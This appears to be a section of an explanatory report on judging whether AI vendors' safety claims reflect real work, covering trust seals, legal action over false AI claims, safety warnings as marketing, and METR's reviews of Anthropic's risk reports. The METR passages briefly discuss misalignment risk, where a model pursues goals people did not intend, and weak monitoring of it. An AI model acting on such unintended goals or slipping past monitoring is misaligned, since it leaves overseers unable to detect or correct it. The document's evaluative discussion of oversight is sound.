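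A badge can even mislead. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites and told consumers that it rechecked the sites every year. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2014 that TRUSTe had skipped the yearly check more than 1,000 times, and the company paid $200,000 to settle. Benjamin Edelman found in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Sites with bad reputations have more to gain from a seal, so they may be the most eager to buy one that is easy to get.

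Edelman found no such problem with a rival seal that had somewhat stricter requirements, so certificates aren't necessarily worthless. A buyer assessing an AI certificate would want to know how many applicants failed and how often the certifier has withdrawn a certificate.

### False claims and the law

American authorities have punished some false claims about AI, which makes lying more expensive. In March 2024 the SEC, the US stock market regulator, fined the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they didn't, though neither case was about safety.

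In December 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision of claiming without good evidence that its facial recognition software had no racial or gender bias. A settlement bars the company from making such claims unless it has tested them properly. A few months earlier, the Texas attorney general had settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software for summarising patients' records. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the attorney general said was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to explain to customers how it calculates such figures.

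In both cases, the company had made a specific, testable claim. Claiming to be "committed to responsible AI" is much less risky, because a court would probably treat this as promotional talk, as one did with Gartner's description of its research as independent and objective. Some companies may therefore respond to enforcement by making vaguer claims instead of doing more testing. Enforcement helps buyers most when they insist on a number in the contract, because the vendor must then test the number or risk making a false statement.

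### Are warnings a form of advertising?

Critics have long suspected that AI developers warn about their products to advertise them. A company that says its model could help someone build a weapon is also telling customers that the model is powerful. In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel used the term "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats inflated claims about a technology and so helps promote it.

In a post on X, Bass (2026) makes the harsher accusation that many AI safety organisations depend on donors whose wealth is in Anthropic shares, and that the company needs these organisations because they "drive hype for the models". He doesn't prove the financial claims. Even if true, they would show that some people gain from both the warnings and the sales, not that the warnings cause the sales.

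Critics often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company withheld the full version because of concerns about misuse, and the decision made headlines around the world. It released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In hindsight this looks like a publicity stunt, but a cautious company that didn't know whether the model was dangerous would have behaved the same way.

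The best argument that safety warnings aren't just marketing is that some companies have given up money to act on them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a public exchange between Dario Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic. Amodei listed actions that he said had cost the company money, including strict filters against biological weapons, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Calvin pointed to Anthropic's heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and to a new safety policy that dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk.

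Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's actions were costly, but thinks other considerations compelled it to act in several cases. Amodei conceded that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each action. A company can spend a lot on safety while working hard to build the technology it warns about.

The advertising explanation also doesn't fit everything Anthropic publishes. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August 2026 that its filters against biological weapons had not covered its human feedback platforms for eleven months. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A company might advertise that its model is dangerously clever, but not that it had failed to switch on the safeguards.

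An experiment could test whether warnings help sell models. Researchers could show several hundred corporate buyers the same description of a model, add a warning for half of them, and ask what each would pay. If the buyers who saw the warning offered more, warnings would work as advertising, whatever the company intended. The warnings could still be true, so buyers would still have to look at the evidence behind them.

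### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside evaluators can help tell funded safety work from marketing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that misalignment, where a model acts on goals people didn't intend, was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. METR reviewed this argument in October.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) confirmed the section's main conclusion. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July 2026, but they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. The low risk is therefore weak evidence of good safety work, and it will become less reassuring as models improve.

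They also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It did neither, and METR didn't change its conclusions. But when a company has a veto, the public sees only the reviews it allows.

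Anthropic has since given METR more access. From 15 October, six METR employees could use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company gave up its veto over their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up. METR listed the kinds of evidence that were missing, so readers know roughly what was withheld, but they still have to trust METR's judgement of it.

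The wider access did show how close Anthropic's research speedup was to a factor of two. In August, the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was accurate, but few readers would have guessed that the number was so close to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low in July but says that Anthropic's models might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

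Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can act as a check, arguing that it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that the company could revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. METR's criticisms show that these ties haven't silenced it, though nobody can know whether a more distant reviewer would have been harsher. Gyges is right that METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent, whereas a bank can't refuse its regulator access.

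### Signs of funded work

Headcount is the easiest sign to check and one of the easiest to inflate, since a company can count lawyers and managers who spend an hour a week on AI. The safety team's budget and authority are more informative. A company is probably funding real safety work if its safety team has its own budget and has stopped or changed a launch in the past year. A team that can only advise may face the same problems as the people Ali and colleagues interviewed.

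Delays are harder to fake because they cost sales, but a company can still present an ordinary delay as a safety measure. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed part of their models' training to improve safety after a series of incidents. Outsiders don't know how fast the training would otherwise have gone. A delay is better evidence if the company had already announced a release date, and if it publishes the test result that led to the delay.

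A company that tests more will find more problems, so the number of failures it publishes can be misleading. For example, one vendor might run 1,000 tests and report 20 failures, while another runs 50 and reports five. If the tests are equally hard, the first vendor's failure rate is 2% and the second's is 10%, even though the first reported four times as many failures. If buyers punished the vendor with the longer list, vendors would learn to stop looking for problems. Buyers should ask how many tests the vendor ran, how long each problem lasted and what the vendor changed afterwards.

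The value of auditors' access as evidence of real safety work depends on its terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. Taking part exposed them to criticism they could have avoided, so it is better evidence than a policy. It would be stronger evidence if the evaluators could choose what to examine, publish without permission and say what the company had withheld, and weaker if the company picked the evaluator and could end the arrangement after a bad review.

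A bank buying a customer-service agent can't send six people to work inside the vendor's offices, but it can ask to run its own test cases on the agent before signing, see the results of tests the vendor failed, and keep the right to repeat the tests after each update. A vendor that has already done this work can agree at little extra cost.
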